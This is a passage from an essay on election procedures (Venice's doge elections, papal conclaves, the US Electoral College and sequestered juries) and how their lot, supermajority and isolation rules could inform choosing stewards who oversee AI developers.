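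As with the list of candidates, several unconnected bodies could contribute, each writing questions, and a lottery could choose among the questions shortly before the test. Where informed people disagree on a question, answers should be marked on their reasoning, whatever they conclude. The organisers could publish each paper and some marked answers afterwards so that outsiders could check for bias. Markers would still have their own opinions about what good reasoning looks like, and in a field as divided as AI safety, those opinions may depend on which side the marker is on.

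### When AI systems can answer the questions

AI systems can now answer most written questions about how they work, including some that many qualified people could not. A test taken at home would therefore measure very little. The Chinese practice of searching candidates and supervising them during the exam still works reasonably well, although a hidden earpiece is harder to find than a book.

Examiners could also question candidates orally, following up on answers to see whether the candidates understand them. But the examiner would then know who the candidate is, which would allow the favouritism that covered names were meant to prevent. A modern version of the red copy could reduce this problem by having one person ask the questions and others mark an anonymous transcript. Candidates could still identify themselves to the markers with code phrases, as they could when their scripts were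 recopied.

A steward will have AI tools at work, so a test that bans them entirely would be unrealistic. Part of the test could measure how many convincing mistakes candidates notice in an AI-written analysis of a risk report. Another part should allow no tools, since the best tools come from the companies the steward is supposed to check. For the same reason, a developer's model should not grade candidates who may later decide whether to release its successor.

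## Alternating lots and votes

An examination can show who is competent to serve, but someone still has to choose among those who pass. From 1268, Venice chose each new doge through ten rounds of lots and votes.

The Venetians reached this design gradually. Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, traces it to the assassination of a doge in 1172, after which a popular assembly lost its vote to eleven electors appointed by the Great Council. From 1178 the Council instead named four men, who chose forty more, and those forty elected the doge by simple majority. Forty votes can tie, as happened in 1229, so the Venetians added a forty-first elector. Until the reform of 1268, the procedure still did not regularly use lots, and anyone who wanted to influence the result could start by approaching the four.

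### The ten rounds

Each college in the table chose or supplied the next one.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from Great Council members aged 30 or over | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 men | 7 of 9 for each |
| 4 | Lot | 12 men | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 men | 9 of 12 for each |
| 6 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 men | 7 of 9 for each |
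| 8 | Lot | 11 men | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 men | 9 of 11 for each |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* reproduces a chronicler's account of the first election under these rules. Each Council member took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a parchment slip marked "Lector", or elector. Officials broke the balls open in front of everyone. The chronicler writes that eight of the twelve men in round 5 had to agree, where modern accounts give nine. The winner was Lorenzo Tiepolo, whose father had also been doge, so the new method did not favour an outsider in its first election.

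Electing a Venetian doge took less time than the many rounds might suggest. Molinari reports that the first nine rounds took three days on average. The forty-one final electors sometimes agreed within hours, but in 1618 they took thirty days to elect Nicolò Donà.

### What the lots and votes add

The lots made it hard for a man who wanted to be doge to prepare, because he could not know which nine Council members would come out of the second draw. Even if he won them over, three more draws followed. The first draw adds nothing mathematically, because drawing thirty men and then nine of them gives everyone the same chance as drawing nine directly. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect it was included because the Council had about 480 members in 1268, and it is difficult to mix 480 balls properly in an urn.

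The votes let the electors judge who should take part. Forty-one men drawn by lot straight from the Council would have included some whom nobody trusted with the decision. Under the Venetian rules, each of the forty-one needed the approval of at least nine of the eleven men who chose them. The votes also enlarged the colleges, so the next lot could be drawn from a larger group.

In every vote before the last, a candidate needed approval from three quarters of the college, rounded up, a pattern that Mowbray and Gollmann believe they were the first to notice. With colleges of these sizes, even four smaller blocs acting together could not elect anyone the largest bloc opposed. The 1178 rule, which required three votes out of four, had used the same fraction.

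The final requirement, 25 of 41, is lower, perhaps because agreement is harder in a large college. The Venetians may have chosen 25 because Venice had 24 traditional founding families, and 25 votes guaranteed the doge at least one supporter from outside them. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, point out that the number fits a modern formula. Under certain conditions on voters' preferences, a threshold set by this formula ensures a single winner and rules out cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Nobody in 1268 could have derived the formula, but the Venetians had a century of trial and error to draw on.

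### A model with two blocs

To estimate how often a minority would win, Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the Council consists of two blocs, each with its own candidate, and that nobody changes sides. A bloc with enough seats in a college to meet the approval requirement fills the next college with its own members. If neither bloc has enough, they split the next college in proportion to their current seats. In the model, the last college decides by simple majority rather than by the 25 votes actually required. The model also leaves out the family rule.

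The picture of two blocs is plausible. Molinari notes that Venice's nobility was divided into old and new houses that often fought over the dogeship, and that the old houses frequently voted together in the Great Council. But real elections had more than two candidates, and voters could be persuaded to change their minds.

In the model, a bloc's chance of winning depends almost entirely on how many of the nine seats it gets in the second draw. Seven seats guarantee a win for any bloc with at least 43 members in the whole Council. The bloc fills the forty with its own members, so the twelve, the twenty-five and the next nine are all members too. The college of forty-five then includes at most two outsiders. Even if the lot picks both for the eleven, the bloc still has the nine votes it needs to choose all forty-one electors.

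A bloc with two or fewer of the nine seats always loses, because its opponents have the seven votes needed. If it has three to six seats, later draws can still change the balance. A bloc with four seats, for example, would get 17 or 18 of the forty places, but its share could rise or fall when twelve of the forty are chosen by lot. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that it wins 39% of the time.

Let *q* be a bloc's share of a large electorate and *a*ᵢ its chance of winning once it has *i* of the nine seats. Its overall chance is the sum, over every *i* from 0 to 9, of

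C(9, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)⁹⁻ⁱ × *a*ᵢ,

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* seats out of nine. The next table works this out for a bloc with 30% of the electorate.

| Seats among the nine | Chance of getting them | Chance of winning from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 46.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 19.6% | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 17.2% | 39.3% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 7.4% | 60.7% | 4.5 points |
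| 6 | 2.1% | 80.5% | 1.7 points |
| 7–9 | 0.4% | 100% | 0.4 points |

The contributions add up to about 19%. In an ordinary majority vote, the same bloc would never beat a united opposition.

The later rounds add more to a minority's chance of winning than one might expect. If nine men drawn by lot elected the doge by majority, a 30% bloc would win about 10% of the time. The three-quarters requirement stops opponents with five or six of the nine seats from deciding the outcome alone, and each later lot gives the minority another chance. Mowbray and Gollmann found that every extra pair of rounds helps minorities, but by less each time, and that going from ten rounds to twelve would have changed very little.

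### Buying a doge

Suppose an attacker bribes Council members before the first draw, and everyone he has not bribed supports one rival. To give his candidate a 90% chance of winning, he needs to bribe about 77% of the electorate, or roughly 370 of 480 men. Under majority rule, bribing 241 would guarantee a win.

Majority rule is the better defense against an attacker who would settle for a small chance of winning. With 23% of the electorate, he would get nothing under majority rule, but he wins about one election in ten when lots and votes alternate. If he could pay to keep that 23% on his side through ten elections, he would have a 65% chance of winning at least one. Venice elected a doge about once every seven years, so he would have had to keep paying for about 70 years. A body that fills a seat every year would give him ten attempts in a decade.

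The model therefore doesn't show whether a minority's chance of winning is good or bad. The 30% bloc's 19% chance protects it from permanent exclusion if it consists of honest people with an unpopular view, but if the bloc has taken bribes, 19% is how often the safeguard fails. Venice had reason to welcome minority victories, because families with no hope of the dogeship might have turned to violence, as excluded families did in other Italian cities. A process for choosing AI stewards might instead need to guard against a minority made up of a developer's friends.

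As with the Athenian juries, the protection lasts only until the names are known. After the second draw, an attacker with 43 supporters in the Council had to win over only seven identifiable men.

### When the blocs must bargain

If each bloc has between three and six of the nine seats, neither can fill the next college alone. Either could hold up the election indefinitely, so they have to negotiate. With 480 electors, such a split becomes more likely than not once the smaller bloc has 138 members, about 29% of the total.

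| Smaller bloc's share | Wins if nine men drawn by lot decide by majority | Wins under the Venetian rules | Can force a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 26% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 19% | 53% |
| 40% | 27% | 33% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% |

The power to force a negotiation is valuable even to a bloc that later loses, because the bloc can ask for concessions in return for its agreement. Whether a bloc has this power depends only on the draw and the seven-vote requirement, while its chance of winning also depends on how the blocs behave once they are deadlocked.

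Mowbray and Gollmann also asked what size of bloc would benefit its members most, assuming that a successful candidate divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Each new supporter makes victory more likely but reduces everyone's share. Under majority rule, the best size is just over half the votes, since more supporters would only dilute the reward. Under the Venetian rules, it is 357 out of 480, about three quarters of the electorate, and a bloc of that size wins roughly 87% of the time. The procedure gives even greedy electors a reason to build a broad coalition. In practice the incentive was probably weak, since the law made it hard for a doge to profit from his office.

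To see how compromise candidates might emerge, Mowbray and Gollmann ran a simulation without the two blocs. They gave every elector a random list of ten preferred candidates and assumed that each college chose people with tastes similar to its own. They ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists but different draws. One candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times, although no candidate had started with more than a small advantage. Going from six rounds to eight helped the favourites considerably, but further rounds made little difference. The simulated electors did not bargain or bribe anyone, so the result shows only that alternating lots and votes can concentrate scattered support.

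Mowbray and Gollmann propose a version that needs only seven rounds instead of ten. In each of three cycles, a lot picks nine people, who then elect forty-five, each of whom needs seven approvals. The last forty-five choose the winner. In the two-bloc model, a minority's chance of winning differs from its chance under the original by less than a tenth of a percentage point for blocs of every size.

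"Electing the Doge of Venice" suggests that the Venetians kept the longer procedure partly as "security theatre", a public display of taking security seriously. Over several days the nobles watched one another swear oaths and submit to the draw, which may have made the losers more willing to accept the result. This is a guess about motives, but the Venetians certainly liked ceremony, and the election ended with days of processions and parties.

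### Molinari on supermajorities

Molinari studied a simpler procedure to separate the effects of the lot from those of the supermajority. A lot picks *c* electors from an assembly with two blocs, and a candidate needs *t* of their votes. If neither side has *t* votes, Molinari assumes that each wins with a probability equal to its share of the college. The smaller bloc's chance of winning is therefore

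Σ *p*ₓ(*x*/*c*) for *x* from *c* − *t* + 1 to *t* − 1, plus Σ *p*ₓ for *x* from *t* to *c*,

where *p*ₓ is the probability that it has *x* seats. The first sum covers deadlocks and the second covers outright wins.

Raising *t* helps the smaller bloc, or at least never harms it. It makes an outright win harder for both sides, but the larger bloc loses more because it more often holds most of the seats. With nine electors drawn from a large assembly, a 30% bloc wins 10% of the time under simple majority, 22% if seven votes are needed and exactly 30% if the vote must be unanimous. Molinari proves that the smaller bloc's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly.

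The figure for unanimity depends heavily on the assumption about deadlocks, because nearly every election under that rule ends in deadlock. If deadlocks instead favoured the side that could afford to wait longer, a wealthy minority might win far more often than we would expect from its size.

Very small blocs have less influence in larger colleges. In an assembly of 100 with a four-fifths requirement, a bloc of three has some chance of influencing a college of ten but none in a college of forty, where it would need at least nine members to block anyone. For larger minorities, the effect of college size depends on the supermajority required.

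Molinari's most useful result for preventing bribery is that drawing lots smooths out sudden jumps in a bloc's power. Suppose that, without lots, all 100 people vote and a candidate needs 80 votes. A bloc needs 21 votes to block a candidate, so the 21st is worth a great deal of money to a briber. With lots, each extra vote makes less difference. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, one more bribed elector in 480 raises an attacker's chance of success by at most about a third of a percentage point, so a briber has to buy many votes to get a noticeable return.

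### Foscari's tenth ballot

The best-known story of manipulation comes from the last round, when no further drawing of lots could disrupt a plan. According to WEHD's *Francesco Foscari*, the dying doge, Tommaso Mocenigo, warned in 1423 against choosing Foscari, who he thought would drag Venice into costly wars. The favourite was an admiral, Pietro Loredan, but Foscari's supporters had allegedly hidden their strength by backing a candidate nobody wanted. When they switched to Foscari in the tenth ballot, he received one vote more than he needed.

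Foscari gained nine votes between the two ballots, so the trick would have needed only nine men to hide their support. An innocent explanation fits the voting figures equally well. After nine failed ballots, some electors may have given up on their favourites and settled for a man they could live with.

The rules of 1268 made such a scheme easier because the electors considered one candidate at a time. Each elector had to decide on Foscari without knowing which candidates would come next or how the other electors would vote on them. The Venetians later switched to voting on all the candidates at once, though nobody knows exactly when. This was a true approval vote, in which each elector says yes or no to every candidate. Supporters of a minor candidate can then approve him without helping anyone they dislike. Mowbray and Gollmann speculate that Loredan might have won under this rule.

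Simultaneous voting reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a ballot fails and the college votes again, a group can still hide its strength in the early ballots. But it can no longer exploit the order in which candidates come up, and the other electors can show at once which alternatives they would accept.

Foscari stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The other doges elected under these rules served a median of six years. One reason may be that electors preferred old men, to limit the risk of a life appointment. A single successful manoeuvre could matter for decades if the winner was young enough.

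### Votes for sale

Poor nobles sold their votes mainly in elections to Venice's lesser offices. There were about 450 of these at the end of the fourteenth century and more than 1,000 a hundred years later, with terms of six to sixteen months. Rando's *Voces, texerae, manus* describes how the Great Council filled them. Several committees of nine were chosen by lot, and their members proposed candidates. A candidate with the support of two thirds of a committee went forward to a vote of the whole Council, where a simple majority was enough to beat the other candidates.

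Many noble families lost their money around the time of a war with Genoa that ended in 1381, but they kept their seats. Some of their members would vote for whoever promised them advantages, and by the late fifteenth century the resulting voting blocs visibly threatened the elections. Officials took part in the corruption too. *Vote-Getter Arrested* (2013), quoting the diary of the Venetian chronicler Marino Sanudo, records that in August 1496 the authorities arrested several of the clerks who carried the ballot boxes in the Great Council.

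The doge's election seems to have suffered less from bribery than elections to lesser offices. Molinari writes that serious scandals were rare and came mostly in the republic's declining years. Since the same nobles took part in both kinds of election, the difference in procedure may help explain this. A poor noble could count on voting for lesser offices at every Council meeting, so his vote had a steady price. But he was unlikely ever to be one of the forty-one who chose a doge, so a briber would not pay him much in advance.

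The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of election differed in other ways. For example, the doge's electors were secluded, and his office offered limited profit. There were also only 75 elections for doge in over five centuries, while Venice held hundreds of lesser contests every year, so people had far more chances to be caught cheating in those.

Some Venetian nobles obtained lesser offices without election. The councils could award a post as a favour, and an influential man could reward his clients by supporting their petitions. Stricter voting rules would not have affected these appointments. Rando cites a complaint of 1501 that only about 30 of some 120 to 130 posts for young nobles as crossbowmen were still open to election.

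The dogeship also stayed within a narrow part of the closed ruling class. The 75 doges shared only 44 surnames, and more than a third came from 13 of the 24 founding families. Alternating lots and votes helped stop any one family from dominating the others, but it did not protect ordinary Venetians from the ruling families as a group.

Even within a ruling class, a complex selection procedure could be unfair. In 1528 Genoa organised its nobility into 28 groups and gave them equal representation through a complex mixture of lots, nominations and votes. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the procedure with data on that year's nobles and found it heavily biased. The reform did not bring the nobles peace. Designers can now easily calculate the effect of adding rounds to a procedure, which was impossible in 1528, and they should do so before relying on those rounds.

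### The US Electoral College

The framers of the US Constitution also put temporary electors between the public and the head of state, but they did not use lots. Each state appoints electors, who meet only to vote for president. In *Federalist* No. 68 (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the arrangement as an obstacle to "cabal, intrigue, and corruption". He argued that nobody could bribe the electors in advance because they would not be appointed until the election. Members of Congress and federal officials could not serve, which kept out people who depended on the sitting president. The electors would also vote in their separate states, which would make them harder to organise or stir up.

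Hamilton expected the electors to deliberate. Within a few elections, parties were nominating electors who had pledged to vote for the party's candidate. In 1796 Samuel Miles, a Pennsylvania elector, defied his party by voting for Thomas Jefferson instead of John Adams, and an angry voter complained that he had chosen Miles to act, not to think. By 1800 party discipline was so strict that every Republican elector voted for both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr. The two tied, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chiafalo v. Washington* that states may punish electors who break their pledges.

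Hamilton had guarded against someone corrupting the electors after their appointment. The parties took control earlier, by deciding who became an elector. They could do this because the public voted for electors whose names and loyalties were known beforehand. In Venice a bloc could extract promises from its own members, but it could not choose which of them would be drawn by lot for the nine.

Choosing electors by lot would not have kept parties out of American presidential elections. If a state had drawn its electors from a large pool of citizens, most of those citizens would soon have supported a party and would have voted for its candidate without pledging to. Drawing lots prevents anyone from handpicking the most loyal people. That protection matters most when people in the pool have not yet settled their opinions or when loyalty depends on payment.

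Pledges are not always corrupt either. Most Americans came to want electors to carry out the voters' choice, and a pledged elector does that more faithfully than an independent one. But a pledge to the developer would defeat the purpose of a body that is supposed to use its own judgement about the safety of an AI system.

### With sixty electors

A modern electorate for AI stewards might have only a few dozen people, too few for the full Venetian procedure. In an electorate of sixty, a college of forty-five would include three quarters of the members, so voting people into it would exclude very few and the later rounds would achieve little. A single draw of nine, followed by a vote in which a candidate needs seven approvals, would keep the most important features.

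Suppose an attacker bribes some of the sixty before the draw and the rest oppose him. If all sixty voted, he would need 31 people to win by simple majority, or 45 if a three-quarters majority were required. With the draw and the seven-vote requirement, he needs 52 to have a 90% chance of controlling the vote outright. Most of the extra protection comes from the supermajority.

The lot does more to prevent obstruction. Under a three-quarters requirement, any 16 of the sixty could block every candidate if there were no lot. The lot leaves those 16 with a 45% chance of getting the three seats they would need to block. Obstruction matters because a developer may gain from an empty seat, as the vacancy on Anthropic's board in 2026 showed. Venice could wait for its electors to agree, but an AI trust would need a rule for resolving deadlock.

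Sixty people are also much easier to approach than 480. The Venetian model's percentages still roughly hold, but 77% of sixty is only 46 people, and a large AI company could find a plausible reason to hire or fund that many. Below about twenty electors, the draw adds very little protection. With twelve, a three-quarters requirement alone forces an attacker to bribe nine people, and drawing nine of the twelve raises the number to ten. Anthropic's four sitting trustees could not use the method without bringing in outside electors.

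Two other Venetian rules would work even in a small electorate. Voting on all the candidates at once takes no extra effort and removes the advantage of controlling the voting order. The rule against two relatives in one college could be adapted to bar two people with the same employer or main funder. With sixty electors from at least nine organisations, officials could still fill a college of nine, and no developer could have more than one of its own employees there, whatever the result of the draw.

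## Isolating the electors

Venice made bribery difficult by making it hard to predict who the electors would be. The Catholic Church can't do this, because the cardinals who elect a pope are public figures whom anyone can approach for years beforehand, so it cuts them off from the outside world while they vote.

### How the Church came to lock its electors in

In 1159 a disputed election left two men claiming to be pope. One of them, Alexander III, eventually prevailed, and in 1179 his council at the Lateran decreed that two thirds of the cardinals could elect a pope even if the other third refused to agree. The council blamed earlier splits on "the audacity of wicked ambition", as translated in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*. The rule made results hard to overturn, because a loser with a third of the votes had to win over half of the winner's supporters to reach two thirds.

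It also allowed slightly more than a third of the cardinals to block any candidate. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals met at Viterbo, north of Rome, and took almost three years to replace him. Reese (2022) recounts that the townspeople locked them in, tore the roof off the building and fed them bread and water. The cardinals held out for more than a year after the doors closed, although this is the standard story of how confinement forces a decision. They eventually handed the choice to a committee of six.

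The new pope, Gregory X, made confinement law in 1274, over the cardinals' objections. Under his decree *Ubi periculum*, they had to share one room, each with a single servant unless he was ill, and nobody could send them messages. After three days they got only one dish at each meal, and after five more days only bread, water and wine. They also lost their income from the papal treasury during the election.

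The first election under the decree, in January 1276, took one ballot. Pope Adrian V suspended the rules that July, and a later vacancy lasted more than two years. Celestine V restored them in 1294, and the next election again took one ballot. This is fairly good evidence that confinement speeds up elections, though it did not always work. The election of 1314–16 took over two years, partly because the cardinals fled their first meeting place. In *Electing the pope*, Ponsatí and Zápal (2026) count at least four conclaves that lasted more than 100 days in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Confinement could also be dangerous. Eight cardinals died of malaria during a 19-day conclave in the summer of 1623, according to CBS News' *Pope Changes Rules For Papal Elections*.

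A secret ballot protects electors from the winner as well as from outsiders. Before 1621, cardinals could also elect a pope by gathering round a candidate and paying him homage, so anyone who held back risked making an enemy of the next pope. Gregory XV introduced the secret written ballot that year, with one name on each paper and a ban on voting for oneself.

### The conclave of May 2025

Most of the current rules come from *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996). Until the cardinals announce a result, they may not write to outsiders, telephone them, read newspapers or watch television. A committee of three cardinals and the official in charge during the vacancy must approve any exception for grave and urgent reasons. The three cardinals are drawn by lot and replaced every three days, which leaves little time for anyone to gain influence over them.

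The rules also make it hard for a cardinal to prove how he voted. He disguises his handwriting, and officials burn the ballots along with any notes. The only official record of the totals goes to the new pope in a sealed envelope.

The 2025 conclave had 133 electors. Each swore secrecy with a hand on the Gospels, and the master of ceremonies then ordered everyone else out of the Sistine Chapel (L'Osservatore Romano, 2025). The cardinals had already given up their phones. The Vatican also planned to switch off its mobile signal and use jammers around the chapel, according to Braithwaite, Danaher and Lamb's *Vatican to deactivate mobile phone signal ahead of secret meeting*. Electricians, plumbers and lift operators also took an oath, and slept in the Vatican without contact with their families. Security teams searched the chapel and the cardinals' residence for hidden microphones, according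 to SIR's *Total secrecy*.

A phone still got into the conclave that elected Pope Leo. Just before the first vote, security officials detected an active mobile connection, and an elderly cardinal found the phone in his pocket. *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (McElwee, 2026) takes the story from a book by two Vatican correspondents, who do not suggest that the cardinal had any motive. The monitoring caught this mistake, but finding a recorder that transmitted nothing would have required searching the cardinals themselves.

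### Crowds, payments, vetoes and leaks

Locking electors in does not protect them from a crowd outside. In 1378 the cardinals met in Rome after the popes had spent most of seven decades at Avignon. Most of the electors were French, and a Roman crowd demanded a Roman pope, or at least an Italian one. The cardinals chose an Italian archbishop, who became Urban VI, and the crowd broke in before they had announced the result. Within months most of the cardinals declared that they had voted out of fear, and they elected a rival pope. The resulting schism lasted until 1417.

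Fear may not have been the cardinals' only reason for undoing the election. They had attended Urban's coronation and worked with him for weeks, and they turned against him after he began to insult and threaten them. But the crowd had given them a plausible excuse. Any body that isolates its electors should set a short deadline, starting once the electors are safe, for claims that someone threatened them.

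In the papal conclave of 1492, the alleged buyer and seller of votes were both among the isolated electors. Rodrigo Borgia became Pope Alexander VI with the help of a rival, Ascanio Sforza. A diarist of the time reported that four mules had carried silver from Borgia's house to Sforza's. That may be gossip, but it is better established that Sforza received Borgia's old post as vice-chancellor, one of the most lucrative in the Church.

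Julius II later decreed that a purchased election was void. This took away what the buyer had paid for, but it gave every disappointed faction a reason to make accusations. The current rules excommunicate the buyer and seller but let the result stand, so that nobody can challenge a pope by alleging bribery. They also cancel any promise of a vote, even a sworn one, but allow cardinals to exchange views, and in practice only the cardinals can tell whether a conversation has become a deal.

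Several Catholic monarchs interfered more openly, claiming the right to veto one candidate through a friendly cardinal. In 1903 the cardinal of Kraków announced Austria's veto of Mariano Rampolla, who was leading. Rampolla kept his support at first, but Giuseppe Sarto overtook him and won. Sarto had already been gaining votes, so it is unclear whether the veto decided the election. As Pope Pius X, Sarto banned such vetoes in 1904. John Paul II's rules forbid cardinals to pass on a government's objection even as "a simple desire".

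Secrecy after the conclave has been the hardest rule to enforce. CERGE-EI's *Conclave Insider*, an interview with Zápal, describes how Romans used to bet on papal elections and how bookmakers with better sources could offer better odds. The book about the 2025 conclave uses unnamed sources to reconstruct the voting ballot by ballot. The rules threaten staff who break secrecy with automatic excommunication, but the clause on cardinals who talk afterwards relies on their consciences and specifies no punishment, although SIR reported that cardinals face the same penalty.

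Isolation also begins late, so someone who wanted to sway a conclave would do better to plant a story a week beforehand than to smuggle in a phone. *What a new book tells us about the conclave* (McLellan, 2026) describes two stories that reportedly influenced cardinals before the conclave. One was an article saying that Pope Francis had not wanted Pietro Parolin, his secretary of state, to succeed him. The other was the reaction to a video of Luis Antonio Tagle, a Filipino cardinal, singing John Lennon's "Imagine".

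Popes influence the choice even earlier, because they appoint the cardinals. Francis had appointed about four fifths of the cardinals who voted in 2025. In October 2026 his successor, Leo XIV, made Tagle dean of the College of Cardinals. The dean helps run the discussions before a conclave. Winfield (2026), in *Pope Leo lays groundwork for future conclave by naming Filipino cardinal*, noted that the post raised Tagle's profile as a possible pope.

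Once inside, electors may give small things too much weight. At the 2025 conclave, Péter Erdő, a leading conservative, was chosen by lot to read out the first ballots, and his voice weakened as he went on. Some cardinals later said he "looked very old". The next morning Robert Prevost was chosen by lot for the same job. He read steadily, and that afternoon he was elected pope, as Leo XIV. The cardinals may have been explaining their votes in hindsight, but a body choosing AI stewards could avoid this kind of influence by having someone who is not a candidate read the ballots.

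### The rule that rewarded waiting

In 1996 John Paul II gave the cardinals a way to end a deadlock. After 33 unsuccessful ballots, or 34 if they had voted on the first day, a majority of them could lower the requirement for election from two thirds to a simple majority. With up to four ballots a day and pauses for prayer, they would reach that point in less than two weeks.

The 2005 conclave had 115 electors. A candidate needed 77 votes, so 39 cardinals could block him. But 58 determined supporters could wait until a simple majority of 58 was enough. Their opponents could then only delay the result, and would annoy the next pope by doing so. Reese argues that this made it impossible for a minority to stop Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI.

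The conclave ended before the lower threshold took effect. According to an anonymous cardinal's diary published later that year, Ratzinger had 72 votes on the third ballot, while Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, had 40, just enough to block him. The minority then gave way, and Ratzinger reportedly won on the fourth ballot with 84 votes. This fits Reese's argument, but minorities often give way to a strong front-runner under ordinary rules too.

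In 2007, Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot. His *Normas Nonnullas* (2013) confirmed that after the same number of failed ballots, only the two leading candidates remain eligible, and they cannot vote. With 133 electors, that would leave 131 voters, so a candidate would need 88 votes and 44 voters could block him. Reese thinks this is worse than the 1996 rule because the cardinals can no longer turn to a third candidate once the run-off begins.

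*An axiomatic analysis of the papal conclave* (2019) suggests considering a lottery to resolve deadlocks. To compare the options, suppose 60% of electors want A and 40% want B. Each elector values a win by their favourite at 1, by the rival at 0, and by a compromise candidate, C, at 0.7. Suppose also that delay doesn't reduce these values.

| If the deadlock continues | A's supporters can expect | B's supporters can expect | Is C better for both sides? |
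|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority decides | 1 | 0 | No |
| A run-off never reaches two thirds | 0 | 0 | Yes, but only before the run-off starts |
| An equal lottery decides between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A lottery weighted by votes decides | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |

Under the 1996 rule, A's supporters have no reason to accept C. The run-off gives both sides a strong reason to settle beforehand, so Reese's objection matters most if each side expects the other to give in. Either lottery encourages compromise without risking an endless vacancy. The weighted lottery seems safer, because an equal lottery would give a small faction an even chance of winning if its candidate reached the final two.

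Ponsatí and Zápal offer a mathematical argument for the two-thirds threshold. Suppose a candidate needs *Q* votes from *n* electors to win. They call a candidate "electable" if at least *Q* electors would rather have him than vote forever, and "stable" if fewer than *Q* electors prefer any given rival to him. Raising *Q* makes it easier to find a stable candidate but harder to find an electable one.

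Suppose *n* electors are choosing among three candidates, each elector would accept two of them, and winning takes *Q* votes. If no candidate is stable, at least *Q* electors must prefer A to B, at least *Q* must prefer B to C, and at least *Q* must prefer C to A, for a total of at least 3*Q* preferences. Each elector can consistently hold at most two of these three preferences, so the total cannot exceed 2*n*. Such a cycle is therefore impossible if *Q* is more than 2*n*/3. A similar count shows that at least one candidate must be electable if *Q* is less than 2*n*/3 + 1. With 133 electors, the only whole number between those limits is 89, the number of votes required in the 2025 conclave.

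The result depends on the assumptions. If each elector would accept three of four candidates, the same reasoning gives a requirement of three quarters. If each would accept only one of three, no requirement can guarantee success. "Stable" is also a modest standard, since 60% of the electors might still prefer someone else. In a college of nine choosing among three candidates, no vote requirement meets both conditions. Six votes guarantee an electable candidate, but guaranteeing a stable one takes seven, the number required in Venice's colleges of nine.

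### What juries add

Judges sometimes isolate jurors in a hotel to protect them from publicity, bribes and threats. There is good evidence that publicity can affect verdicts. In 1999 the psychologist Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found that people who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were more likely to judge him guilty. The effect was modest on average, and many of the tests used mock jurors. Much less research compares isolated juries with similar juries that went home, and the comparison is difficult because judges usually isolate juries only in unusual trials.

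The drawbacks are easier to see. During O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, the jurors lived in a hotel for almost nine months. The judge dismissed ten of them, and at one point most of those remaining refused to come to court because he had replaced some of their guards. They reached a verdict after deliberating for less than four hours. Some critics thought they were desperate to go home, but they may have found the evidence unconvincing. Long isolation also excludes many people with young children or small businesses, which skews the jury pool.

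New York used to require judges to keep criminal juries together overnight once deliberations began. It relaxed the rule in 1995 and dropped it in 2001, leaving the decision to judges. A few days of isolation also seem reasonable for an AI body making an important decision, but months would probably do more harm than good.

### Which AI decisions suit isolation

Isolating the electors is well suited to filling a vacant seat on an AI trust, because the choice is occasional, the finalists are known in advance, and the electors could probably finish in a weekend. Professional bodies already do something similar. In 2015 the members of the Berlin Philharmonic met at a secret location without their phones to choose a chief conductor. They gave up after 11 hours and several ballots, and chose Kirill Petrenko a month later. An AI trust should therefore settle its deadlock rule before isolating its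 electors.

Isolation would work best immediately after a draw. If officials drew nine electors from a pool of sixty and isolated them at once, a developer would have almost no time to approach them.

Stewards can't be isolated during ordinary oversight, because they need to hear from employees and outside researchers all year. A panel deciding whether to release a model could isolate itself for its final discussion, but it would still need to receive urgent evidence, such as a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards. A small committee chosen by lot could decide what to let through, as in the conclave. Isolation would not have protected OpenAI's board in 2023, because the pressure came after the board announced its decision.

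### Evidence and AI assistants behind closed doors

Cardinals can judge one another from long acquaintance, and in 2025 each received a file of the participants' photographs and biographies, according to Babel's *Vatican to shut down mobile communications during conclave to elect new pope*. Electors judging a model's safety would need far more information. The company and an independent critic could each submit evidence before isolation began, and every elector would receive the same file. Technical advisers could stay inside with the electors, under the same restrictions the Vatican places on its plumbers during a conclave.

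Some questions would still need an answer from the company. Once a day, a clerk could collect them, remove the electors' names so the company couldn't tell who had asked what, send them to the company, and give the written replies to all the electors. If the electors wanted another test of the model, their technical advisers could run it over a monitored connection in a separate room.

An AI assistant hosted by a developer should count as outside contact. The developer could learn from the electors' questions which way they were leaning and adjust the answers. The danger is greatest when the developer is the company under review, but a competitor also has an interest in the outcome. John Paul II's ban on devices that record, reproduce or transmit writing would exclude such an assistant and, read literally, an offline laptop too.

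Banning AI models outright would make it much harder for electors to work through thousands of pages of test results. A reasonable compromise is to let them use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on machines with no outside connection. An independent body could choose the model, fix the version beforehand and give every elector the same one. Working offline would prevent leaks, but the model could still be biased by its training. Electors should therefore use it to find and check passages in the evidence, and not ask it how to vote.

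### How much to keep secret

The public has a claim to know more about how AI stewards are chosen than the conclave's rules would allow. Each elector's vote should remain secret, for the reasons Elster gives. Most other information could be public, including the electors' names, the rules, the evidence (apart from dangerous technical details) and the reasons for the decision. The organisers could publish the electors' names as soon as the doors closed, so that outsiders could report conflicts of interest while there was still time to replace an elector.

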